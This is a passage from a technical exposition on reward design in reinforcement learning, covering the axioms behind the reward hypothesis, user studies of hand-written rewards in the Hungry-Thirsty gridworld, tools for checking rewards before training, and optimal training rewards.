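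Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A strict priority has no such break-even point. Let A be ten deliveries, B nine deliveries, and C an injured patient. If safety comes first without exception, even a tiny chance of C makes the gamble worse than B. But with a reward of 1 per delivery and −1,000,000 per injury, the robot maximizes expected reward by accepting any injury risk below one in a million for one more delivery. In a finite environment, a large enough penalty can still make the right policy optimal, but it can't reproduce the whole ranking, as Skalse and Abate prove for all but degenerate cases. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a separate set of axioms for goals with strict priorities.

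Bowling and colleagues added the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write u for the value of a history and put the same step t in front of two histories, A and B. The axiom then amounts to this:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The earlier step can shrink the difference in value between two options, but it can't reverse it or create a difference where there was none. If you prefer Italian food to Thai food, a bus ride to the restaurant shouldn't change that. But a person who likes both equally and doesn't want the same food twice in a day violates the axiom, because an Italian lunch makes Thai food the better dinner. The corridor task violates it in the same way. Taken alone, keeping left in B is as good as keeping right, so the difference is zero, and multiplying it by γ(t) leaves it at zero. But once the robot has kept left in A, the staff want it to keep left in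 B.

If a goal violates only this axiom, a reward still exists, but it isn't Markov. The designer can reward each step by the amount it adds to the value of the history so far, but calculating that amount may require remembering the whole history. The theorem also lets the discount factor γ(t) vary from step to step, so a goal can pass all five tests and still have no correct reward under the single fixed γ that most algorithms use.

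### Memory, several rewards and constraints

The corridor robot needs very little memory. If its state includes the side it used last, the designer can set the reward to 1 for using that side again and 0 for switching. At γ = 0.9, always-left and always-right then both have a return of 9, because every trip after the first gives a reward of 1, and switching every time has a return of 0.

A goal that depends on more of the past requires more states. Adding the previous action to the state in Hungry-Thirsty would turn 64 states into 384, and a complete record grows with every step. Reward machines, which Skalse and Abate mention as one way to extend Markov rewards, limit this growth by attaching a small automaton to the reward function. The automaton tracks a few relevant facts, such as whether the robot has collected its parcel.

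Some attitudes to risk also require memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. A designer who dislikes variation enough will want the total to be 1 every time, so the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, which it can't do if it has forgotten what that was.

Economists represent caution by valuing money on a curved scale, such as its logarithm. Skalse and Abate show that this doesn't carry over to Markov rewards. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns can differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. So a designer who prefers a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0 generally can't express that caution by writing a second reward that puts the returns on a curved scale. There are exceptions in some environments where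 many trajectories are impossible, but the designer would have to know the environment in detail to use them.

Another remedy is to use several rewards and set a minimum return for each. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the two-state problem this way, and the same numbers work for the corridors after relabelling. The robot gets the pair of rewards (1, −1) whenever it keeps right in A or left in B, and (0, 0) otherwise. A policy passes if its return is at least 2 on the first reward and at least −8 on the second. LR fails because it gets 0 on the first, and RL fails because it gets −10 on the second. LL and RR both pass, with returns of about 4.7 and 5.3 on the first reward and about −4.7 and −5.3 on the second.

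Miura proves that thresholds can separate any acceptable deterministic policies from any unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy makes exactly the same discounted visits as an unacceptable one. The proof may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. Random policies are harder to exclude. A robot that tosses a coin in every corridor uses each side as often, on average, as an equal mixture of LL and RR. It passes the thresholds, and by Miura's theorem it would pass any others that LL and RR pass, although it is the inconsistent robot the staff wanted to avoid.

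A constrained Markov decision process maximises one expected return while keeping others within set thresholds. In the example with deliveries and breakages, the best policy is to toss a coin between the fast and gentle plans. No ordinary reward could make that the only best policy, because an ordinary reward always has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic.

Designers often try to avoid constraints by adding several rewards together with weights, as the health assistant's designer did with steps and sleep. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single reward reproduces a ranking based on several rewards, then a weighted sum of them does too. A single reward normally can't express goals such as "make the worst of the three scores as high as possible". Reinforcement learning can still handle some goals that a single reward can't express, since researchers have special algorithms for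 strict priorities, constraints and some kinds of risk.

An instruction like "you should always be able to return to the start" raises a different problem because it concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does. In a known environment, a designer can penalise every state the agent can't return from. But no single reward works in all environments, and listing those states by hand defeats the purpose of an agent that learns about unfamiliar places. Skalse and Abate sketch a method in which the agent separately learns to estimate whether it can get back and uses that estimate in its reward, but they did not test it.

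### Is the reward hypothesis a dogma?

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the reward hypothesis among the assumptions that the field has accepted too easily. They don't dispute Bowling and colleagues' theorem, but they object that anyone who writes a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five of the theorem's axioms, often without noticing. One of these axioms, completeness, excludes people who think that happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast, have no common measure.

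Independence rules out a common pattern of preferences known as the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1 million replaced by an 89 percent chance of nothing in both options, so independence doesn't allow both preferences.

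Bowling and colleagues had already answered part of this objection by separating the goals people express from how they behave. If the Allais choices are mistakes that people would correct on reflection, a designer shouldn't build them into the goal. This reply is weaker if someone has thought it over and still wants to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

Completeness is harder to give up in practice. A robot that meets a sleeping patient on the quickest route will either go past or go round, so it will act on some ranking even if the manager never settled on one. The designer can at least see where the reward includes a preference the manager didn't have, and ask the manager about it.

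In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) also accept the theorem but argue that living things break the axioms. They point out that evolution produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, that nobody can rank on one scale. That seems to show more about evolution than about any single agent, since a grasshopper's own preferences could still be complete. Their argument about independence is stronger. Body temperature and acidity have lethal limits, so an animal has to keep them within bounds rather than maximise them, which gives its goals the same structure as the limit on breakages. They concede that having several drives doesn't by itself refute the hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine drives into one number.

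*Three Dogmas* recommends only that researchers recognise the limits of scalar rewards and stay open to other ways of describing goals. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and argues for eliminating the reward function, partly because maximising a reward makes an agent's behaviour hard to interpret.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, take a middle position by treating reward as one language among several for stating goals. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself and gets its meaning from the preferences among policies that the whole reward function produces. Fast algorithms can use Markov rewards, but temporal logic can state requirements about order and timing that a Markov reward can't. Their informal summary of the 2021 theorem says that every finite environment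 has an inexpressible task, which is too broad, because in a world with only one state a reward can single out any set of actions.

### A reward that exists but that nobody can write

Failing the check is much more useful to a designer than passing it. After a failure, the designer can add memory, use several rewards or reconsider the goal. Skalse and Abate show that any deterministic policy is optimal under some Markov reward, one that is 0 when the agent takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise. A valid reward therefore exists for every goal whose best policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. But to write that reward for a car, someone would need to know the right action in every traffic situation, which would leave little for the car to learn.

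The algorithm from Abel and colleagues has the same drawback, because Alice must first describe the acceptable policies. Most designers have only a description of the goal and a rough idea of the environment. They can choose the wrong reward values even in Hungry-Thirsty, which has only four, and they can't infer from the existence of a correct reward how much they would need to know to write a safe one.

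## Writing a reward by hand and testing it before training

Even when a goal has a correct reward, somebody has to find its numerical values. Many researchers get no practice at this, because most studies use benchmarks that come with a reward already written, as Roy points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). People who have to write their own mostly guess the values, train an agent, watch what it does, then change the values and train again.

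Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 percent had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* describes a review of papers on autonomous driving with a similar result. In that review, the eight papers whose reward design was explained had all used trial and error.

Each attempt requires a training run and shows the designer only how one algorithm behaved in the situations that happened to come up, so a reward can be wrong even if it passes every trial.

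### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues asked 30 people to write a reward for the Hungry-Thirsty gridworld. The participants, from four US research universities, were 17 PhD students, 7 advanced undergraduates, 5 research master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in their research or passed an in-depth course on it.

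Each participant had an hour to choose the four reward values, a learning algorithm and its settings, including the discount factor. They had to train at least three agents and think aloud as they worked. The reward was supposed to work in every layout. Everyone received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 people worked on the 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 got the 4 × 4 grid.

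Hungry-Thirsty is small enough that a reward can be graded without training an agent. Booth and colleagues used value iteration, which calculates the best policy directly from the world's known rules. They solved each layout once with the plain success count, [0, 0, 1, 1], and once with the participant's reward and discount factor. Then they ran both policies for 100 episodes and counted the steps without hunger. If the counts matched, the reward was valid for that layout.

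Of the 30 participants' rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53 percent) would lead even a perfect learner to do the wrong thing in some layouts.

Most of these experts were students who had an hour, and a professional with several weeks might do better. But a professional usually has to choose more than four numbers, with no exact measure of success to check them against. Ninety-seven percent of the participants also made the job harder than necessary by adding extra rewards or penalties, even though every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1].

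Booth and colleagues trace many of the errors to the participants' habit of ranking the four situations by how good they seemed and then assigning numbers to match, which about 83 percent of them did. One of these participants, P28, gave −1 to the worst situation, 1 to the best, −0.25 to being hungry but not thirsty, and "some arbitrary small value" to the remaining one. But a learning agent adds up its rewards over time, and only 30 percent of the participants mentioned how rewards accumulate or how often the agent would visit each state.

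### Why P25's agent stays at the water

Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and being only hungry is better than being only thirsty. The resulting reward was −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The ranking is reasonable, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

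A simplified version of the world shows why. Suppose the agent gets thirsty exactly 10 steps after a drink, instead of at random, and the food is D steps from the water. The agent can't predict when it will get thirsty, because its state doesn't track time.

An agent that keeps drinking is always hungry and never thirsty, so it earns 0.3 a step. An agent that fetches food walks for D steps at 0.3 each, eats for 10 − D steps at 1 each, and walks back thirsty for D steps at −1 each. (This ignores the −0.35, which could apply for at most one step per trip.) The trip takes 10 + D steps and earns 0.3D + (10 − D) − D = 10 − 1.7D, so the average reward per step is:

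(10 − 1.7D) / (10 + D)

This equals 0.3 when D = 3.5. If the food is any farther away, drinking forever earns more.

| Distance from water to food | Average reward for fetching food | Average reward for drinking forever |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 9 | −0.28 | 0.30 |

P25 worked on the 4 × 4 grid, where the food can be as close as 3 steps. In this simplified world, the reward works at that distance but fails at 5 steps, the shortest distance on the 6 × 6 grid. Someone who tested the reward only in the easiest 4 × 4 layout would see the agent drink, eat and return as it should.

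The same comparison works for other rewards. With a for hungry and thirsty, b for hungry only and d for neither, fetching food earns more than drinking forever if:

(10 − D) × d + D × a > 10 × b

The success count has a = b = 0 and d = 1, so it passes at any distance below 10, which is as far as the agent can get before it becomes thirsty. In P25, both the 0.3 for standing at the water and the −1 for being hungry and thirsty cause trouble. The −1 seems to encourage drinking, but the agent receives it on every step of the way back from a meal. If a stays at −1 and d at 1, b has to be below −0.8 for the reward to work at distance 9. It would be hard to guess that number by asking how bad it is to be hungry.

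Some participants noticed parts of this problem. P5 saw that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too heavy, because the agent would have to incur it on the way back to the water. P23 warned that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward function that Booth and colleagues report for P23 gives 0.5 in that situation, which is too large for the agent to succeed when food and water are in opposite corners.

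### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

An agent may learn easily from one valid reward and barely at all from another, and which one is easier can depend on the algorithm. To see how much, Booth and colleagues built 5,196 reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty from nine possible values for each of the four numbers, leaving out some obviously wrong combinations. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward and ranked the rewards by the number of steps without hunger during training. They then repeated this after changing the discount factor or the learning rate.

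They also trained four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants in the user study had tried: Q-learning; DDQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network; and A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly.

To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's tau, a statistic based on whether the two settings put each pair of rewards in the same order. Tau is 1 if the settings always agree, −1 if they never do, and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree.

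| Settings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that 53 or 54 of every 100 pairs of rewards are in the same order under both settings. Knowing which rewards work well at one discount factor therefore barely helps predict which will work well at another.

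Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because ten agents per reward is not many and rewards that perform about equally well can easily swap places. The repeat runs suggest as much. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] averaged 232,055 of a million training steps without hunger under DDQN and only 107 under A2C. When Booth and colleagues ran that comparison another 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller but still very large gap. In 1,000 further runs, another reward, [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], averaged about 94,000 of 400,000 steps without hunger at γ = 0.8 and 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

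Booth and colleagues call this problem overfitting, a term from supervised learning for a model that fits its training data too closely. A reward is overfit to a learning setting if some other reward does worse in that setting but better across the whole range of settings.

They also looked for overfitting in the user study. They took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easier layouts, and retrained agents on every reward those participants had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. Fifteen of the 22 (68 percent) had dropped a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. P20, for instance, gave up [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] for [−5, 15, 5, 100]. With DDQN, the abandoned reward scored 138,092 steps without hunger, compared with 1,031 for the submitted one.

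The 68 percent is weaker evidence than the 53 percent. A discarded reward counted as "much better" if it led to 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, which is only four more per 200-step episode, and it could do so with any of three algorithms. The test also left out the algorithm and settings the participant had chosen, so it can't show that the final reward was any better with those.

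Overfitting a reward to one algorithm can mislead anyone who compares algorithms. If a team tunes a reward while developing an algorithm, and performance drops when they remove one of the algorithm's components, the component may be useful, or the reward may simply suit the complete version. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as part of the problem and once as an adjustable setting of the learning algorithm. For reward shaping, Knox similarly advises writing the true reward first, keeping any extra rewards in a separate function, and plotting both returns during training. The designer can then see if the shaped return keeps rising while the true one doesn't. In the driving review, none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping described such a separation.

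### Solving a small case exactly

If the task is small or has a small version, a designer can use the same test that Booth and colleagues used for grading. The designer runs value iteration to find the best policy under the proposed reward, then checks whether that policy behaves as intended. The test needs to cover different layouts, because P25's reward fails only when the food is far enough away.

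An exact solution also shows whether bad behaviour comes from the reward or from the learning. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) demonstrates this with a classroom exercise on a small grid with pits. Changing the reward for falling into a pit to +20 makes the nearest pit the best destination, and Q-learning found that policy in all ten runs. The pit becomes the best destination once its reward exceeds about 7.77. If an agent ends up in a pit when the reward is lower than that, it has failed to learn the best policy, and rewriting the reward won't necessarily help. The two cases look the same to an observer, and the tool's developers at first mistook failed learning for reward hacking.

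### Comparing a crash with a parked car

A designer can test a reward by taking a few possible outcomes, adding up the reward for each and checking whether better outcomes get higher totals. This works even for a task like driving through a city, where nobody can calculate the best policy. Knox knows of no more powerful method for finding errors in a reward.

Suppose a car gets 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. If it makes progress for four steps and then crashes, its return is 3, while a car that stays parked gets 0. Knox and colleagues used nine published driving rewards to compare a drive that goes well until a crash halfway with a car that never moves. Seven of the nine gave the drive that crashed a higher return. One of them, from a 2019 paper by Min and colleagues, gives up to 1 per step for driving at 80 km/h and deducts 10 for a collision, so a little over ten steps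 at that speed outweigh the collision.

If the order is right, the next thing to check is how much risk the reward tolerates. In the driving example with a return of 10 for a safe trip, −50 for a crash and 0 for staying parked, let p be the probability of a crash. Driving and parking are equally good when:

10(1 − p) − 50p = 0

This gives p = 1/6. If trips average 10 km, driving earns more than parking as long as the car crashes less than about once every 60 km. Knox converts published rewards into kilometres per collision this way and compares them with the records of American drivers, including drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. A designer who wants no more than one crash in 100,000 trips would have to set the return for a crash at about −1,000,000.

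A very large penalty can also cause problems because some algorithms clip rewards to a narrow range. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision is clipped to −1, the same size as a reward of 1 for reaching the destination.

Knox also recommends rewards whose sum has a plain meaning. If an agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, its return is minus the time taken, so maximising it means arriving quickly. Giving the agent 1 for each step towards the goal has a flaw that is easy to miss. Without discounting, the return is the number of steps taken towards the goal, so the agent can increase it forever by repeatedly stepping away and coming back.

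The discount factor is also worth checking. A reward shrinks to a tenth of its value after log 0.1 / log γ steps, which is 229 steps at γ = 0.99. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, that is about 23 seconds. After 69 seconds, only a thousandth is left, so a collision a minute away hardly affects what the agent learns to do now.

None of these checks requires much knowledge of learning algorithms, so people who know the task could help with them. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, found that people without AI expertise strongly preferred stating goals but could write and interpret reward functions just as well.

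### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues turned the comparison of outcomes into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories or says which of two is better for a number of pairs. The reward and discount factor give each trajectory a return, and so put the same pairs in an order. The coefficient measures how well the two orders agree:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

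P is the number of pairs in the same order and Q the number in the opposite order. X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ those tied only in the person's ranking. This is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, so it also runs from −1 to 1.

P25's reward makes a good test case. Take the simplified world with the food 5 steps away and four runs of 30 steps, each starting just after a drink:

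| Run | Steps without hunger | Return under P25's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two trips to the food | 10 | 3 |
| One trip, then drinking | 5 | 6 |
| Drinking throughout | 0 | 9 |
| Neither eating nor drinking | 0 | −17 |

A person who ranks the runs by steps without hunger would put two trips first, one trip second, and the other two runs tied for last. P25's reward puts the first three runs in reverse order, so three pairs disagree. Two pairs agree, because both rankings place the two runs with meals above the last run. The remaining pair is tied in the person's ranking but not in the reward's. The coefficient is (2 − 3) / √(5 × 6), or about −0.18.

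With the food 3 steps away, the same four patterns last 26 steps and have returns of 9.8, 8.8, 7.8 and −13. Now five pairs agree and none disagree, so the coefficient is 5 / √30, or about 0.91. It is below 1 only because the person considers the last two runs equal. A designer who collected trajectories only from the easy layout would have good reason to trust this reward.

The coefficient counts every pair equally, regardless of its importance. In the driving example, five of the six pairs are in the right order, which gives a fairly high score of 0.67. But the pair in the wrong order concerns whether a car that crashes on one trip in ten should be on the road.

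Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Potential-based shaping, a kind of reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged, also doesn't change the coefficient in tasks that go on forever, as long as the trajectories start in the same way.

Ranking trajectories takes time, so Muslimani and colleagues tested how many a person would need to rank. They scored 54 Hungry-Thirsty rewards on 1,200 trajectories and again on small samples. The average correlation with the full-set scores was 0.83 for samples of 12 trajectories and 0.93 for samples of 25. They took their trajectories from partly trained agents with low, medium and high success, because a sample of similar runs can miss errors that a reward makes on other kinds of runs.

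They then tested whether the score helps people. Eleven practitioners saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, and then chose one reward from each pair of Hungry-Thirsty rewards. When they had only the reward values and the ranking, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time. This rose to 93 percent when they also had the score, and to 95 percent when they had the score and a chart of the two rankings. Their ratings of mental workload fell from 3.19 to below 2 on a seven-point scale. They also tended to finish faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the measured times didn't include the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

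Muslimani and colleagues generated the ranking in this study from the count of steps without hunger instead of asking a real expert, and they judged the agents by the same count. The coefficient therefore included information about the right answer that a real expert's ranking might not have contained.

Without it, participants had trouble recognising one kind of mistake even when a correct alternative was shown alongside. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the worse reward gave a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty, as P25's did, and the better one gave zero or less. Agents trained on those 11 worse rewards averaged fewer than two steps without hunger in a 200-step episode.

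Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. This time the preferences came from one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of these pairs. Whenever they changed a weight, they could see the new returns for both clips in each pair. Six also saw the coefficient.

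Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the five participants who worked without the coefficient. Participants with the coefficient also reported a 30 percent lower workload. The difference in landings was barely statistically significant, and the groups were very small. The control group's standard error was 0.20, which with five people means that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. If one more of the five had written a reward that worked as well, the group's average would have doubled.

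The coefficient didn't save much work either. Participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it. The default Lunar Lander reward led to a successful landing every time.

### Writing a reward without running the environment

These studies relied on recorded trajectories. Producing them for lockdown rules or insulin doses could mean trying bad policies on real people. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes EARS, a method in which people answer questions about imaginary outcomes instead.

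EARS begins with a conversation between two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They settle on a few measurable features. For a pandemic, these might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the rules and the hospital capacity. The models write a short program to measure each feature and estimate its likely range.

The method then creates pairs of outcomes by drawing totals at random from those ranges. One question might be whether few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown are better than more cases under looser rules. The outcomes in a pair differ in at most two features, to make the choice easier, and the method picks pairs that the remaining candidate rewards rank differently. It calculates a weight for each feature from the answers. The health assistant's designer, who had to weigh steps against sleep, could answer such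 questions without naming a number.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared EARS with asking a language model to write the whole reward, in simulations of a pandemic, diabetes treatment and motorway traffic. They measured success with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, using a ranking from a known correct reward in place of a person's. For an insulin task that put the patient's health first, a language model given a realistic description of the objective wrote rewards that scored 0.27 on average. A far more detailed description didn't help, and the rewards scored 0.21. EARS scored 0.85 when a language model answered its questions from the realistic description. EARS usually did at least somewhat better than direct prompting, but it did worse on one of the traffic objectives.

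No people have answered the questions yet. The answers came from the known reward or from a language model, and it's unclear whether a doctor or an official could make sense of imaginary outcomes, some of which could never happen. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also didn't train any agents on the finished rewards, because training takes a long time in these simulations. A coefficient of 0.85 means most pairs are in the right order, but the best policy under the reward could still be a bad one.

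### Scoring the failures of an untrained policy

A designer who already has a policy to improve can test a reward on that policy's behaviour before training starts. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a check for robots whose reward a model computes from camera images. The check needs only a score for each attempt, so it could work for a handwritten reward too.

In one task, a simulated robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. Before training, it succeeded in 17 percent of its attempts, opened the upper drawer instead in 14 percent, and mostly achieved very little in the rest. The reward model, Robometer, gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, compared with an average of 0.32 over all attempts.

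Robometer looked accurate on the usual test, which checks whether successes score higher than failures, because most failures were feeble attempts that scored low. But training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the attempts it can replace. In this task, a wrong-drawer attempt could replace any other attempt, so its score should be compared with the average. Successes scored 0.32 above the average and wrong-drawer attempts scored 0.29 above it, which suggests that training would reinforce both almost equally.

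That is roughly what happened in training, which raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9. When Luo and colleagues instead trained the robot on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer attempts hardly changed.

To run the check, someone lets the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, sorts them into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and compares each group's average score. Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The check's prediction was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made it before training.

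Choosing the right comparison requires some knowledge of the policy. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, but it chose which cube to pick up by position. Each wrong stack therefore took the place of a correct one, so wrong stacks had to be compared only with correct ones. In one arrangement, wrong stacks scored 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, and training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 percent.

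The nine studies cover only two tasks, and in both Luo and colleagues had decided in advance which failure to look for. A designer who hadn't thought of the upper drawer would have grouped those attempts with the other failures, and the low average for all failures would have hidden the problem.

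## Giving a limited learner a reward that differs from the goal

The checks described so far test whether a reward ranks behaviour correctly. A reward can pass all of them and still produce a poor agent, because a learner with limited time, memory or exploration may never find the policy the reward ranks highest. Even a designer who knows the intended objective exactly can therefore do better by training the agent on a different reward.

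Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the example of a chess program whose designer wants it to win as often as possible. A single reward at the end of each game gives the program little to learn from, so it might help to add a reward for taking the opponent's queen, even though the designer doesn't care about queens. Designers usually use the same reward function to judge an agent and to train it, but Sorg uses a separate function for each.

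### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues turned the choice of a training reward into a search problem. It starts from a particular learner, a set of candidate rewards, a range of environments and a fitness function F, which gives a score to the agent's whole life. The optimal reward r* is the candidate with the highest average fitness:

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one life, in which the learner starts from scratch in a randomly drawn environment and trains on r. E is the average over many such lives. Fitness depends on the whole life, including the learner's early mistakes, so a reward that quickly teaches a decent policy can produce higher fitness than one that leads to a perfect policy too late.

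If the candidate rewards include fitness, the optimal reward by definition does at least as well as rewarding fitness directly. Only an experiment can show whether it does better, and by how much.

### A small penalty for thirst

In Hungry-Thirsty, fitness is the number of steps the agent spends without hunger. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards on the 6 × 6 grid, with values between −1 and 1, and gave each agent a life of 75,000 steps. The best reward, in the order used earlier, was [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5]. A hungry agent therefore loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty, although thirst doesn't count towards fitness.

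Many rewards beat the best reward based only on hunger, and all the better ones penalised thirst. Fitness depended heavily on the size of the penalty, with a narrow peak at 0.04. Some rewards kept agents free of thirst much more of the time but left them too little time to eat.

The simplified world from the previous section gives a rough idea of why the penalty has to be small. Fetching food there earns more than drinking forever if (10 − D) × d + D × a > 10 × b. With the food 9 steps away and the best reward's values for b and d, this becomes:

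0.5 + 9a > −0.1

So a must be above about −0.067, which means a penalty of less than 0.057. P25, the participant whose agent stayed at the water, set a to −1.

Another surprise was that the simplest statement of the goal, a positive reward for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because the entries in Q-learning's table begin close to zero. If most steps have a small negative reward, an action's entry falls below zero once the agent tries it, so untried actions look better. A reward of 0 on hungry steps gives the agent no such push to try something new.

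### Opening empty boxes

Singh and colleagues then replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes one step after the agent opens the box, so the agent has to eat at once. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 on each step. Fitness is the number of meals.

In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. The best of 54,000 rewards gave −0.05 on most steps when the agent was hungry, but −0.01 when a box had just opened. Agents trained on it opened boxes throughout the first half of their lives, although this gained them no fitness, and began eating at nearly full speed as soon as food appeared. Agents trained on the best reward based only on fitness had to start learning at that point that boxes were worth opening.

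In Singh and colleagues' later account of the same experiment, the fitness-trained agents mostly waited beside one box until it closed, which takes 10 steps on average. The others ran back and forth between the boxes, which is usually quicker than waiting. Here too, a designer could go too far. With some rewards, the agents kept both boxes open even more often but didn't stop to eat.

### How the gain depends on the learner

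The best training reward can contradict the designer's preferences. Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world has an endless supply of worms in one corner and fish in another. To the designer, eating a worm is worth 0.04 and eating a fish 1. Worms are easy to get, but to catch a fish the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

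The agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. If it lived between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it had too little time left for the learning to be worthwhile, and the best reward heavily rewarded eating worms and heavily penalized eating fish. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward did the opposite. Agents trained on the designer's own values, shifted up or down by whatever constant worked best, switched to fishing only when their lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

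A reward that penalises fish is not valid, because the policy that maximises it avoids what the designer values most. It works only because the learner runs out of time. If the training time is later doubled and the reward is kept, the agent will still avoid fish.

Sorg argues that a reward that differs from the goal is worthwhile because the learner is limited. To test this, Sorg put an agent in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. Whenever the agent ate the worm, another appeared in a different corridor. The agent could see the worm, but it planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. From the farthest position, it needed to look 8 steps ahead to find a plan that ended in eating the worm. The designer judged the agent by how many worms it ate, and could add a reward for actions the agent hadn't taken recently in the same situation.

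With no planning, the agent moved at random whatever its reward, so the extra reward made no difference. The extra reward also made no difference with 8 or more steps of planning, because the agent already behaved as well as possible when rewarded only for meals. Between these extremes, the extra reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

The gain can be much larger if the agent's model of its world is wrong. In another version, Singh and colleagues hid the worm until the agent was on top of it. The agent could plan any number of steps ahead, but its model had no memory, so it kept predicting food where the agent had eaten before.

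| Training reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Meals only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Mostly for actions not taken recently, with some for meals | 408.7 |

The agent that pursued the designer's goal directly did far worse than one that wandered about. Changing the reward only partly made up for the agent's limits. In Sorg's longer runs, the same limited agent ate about 0.075 worms per step with its best reward, while an agent that kept track of which corridors it had checked ate about 0.115. The second agent needs more memory and computation, so it isn't always an option, but a designer who has enough of both should try a better learner as well as a different reward.

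### Potential-based shaping

Someone who only wants to speed up learning may not want to risk changing the best policy. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards are guaranteed not to change it.

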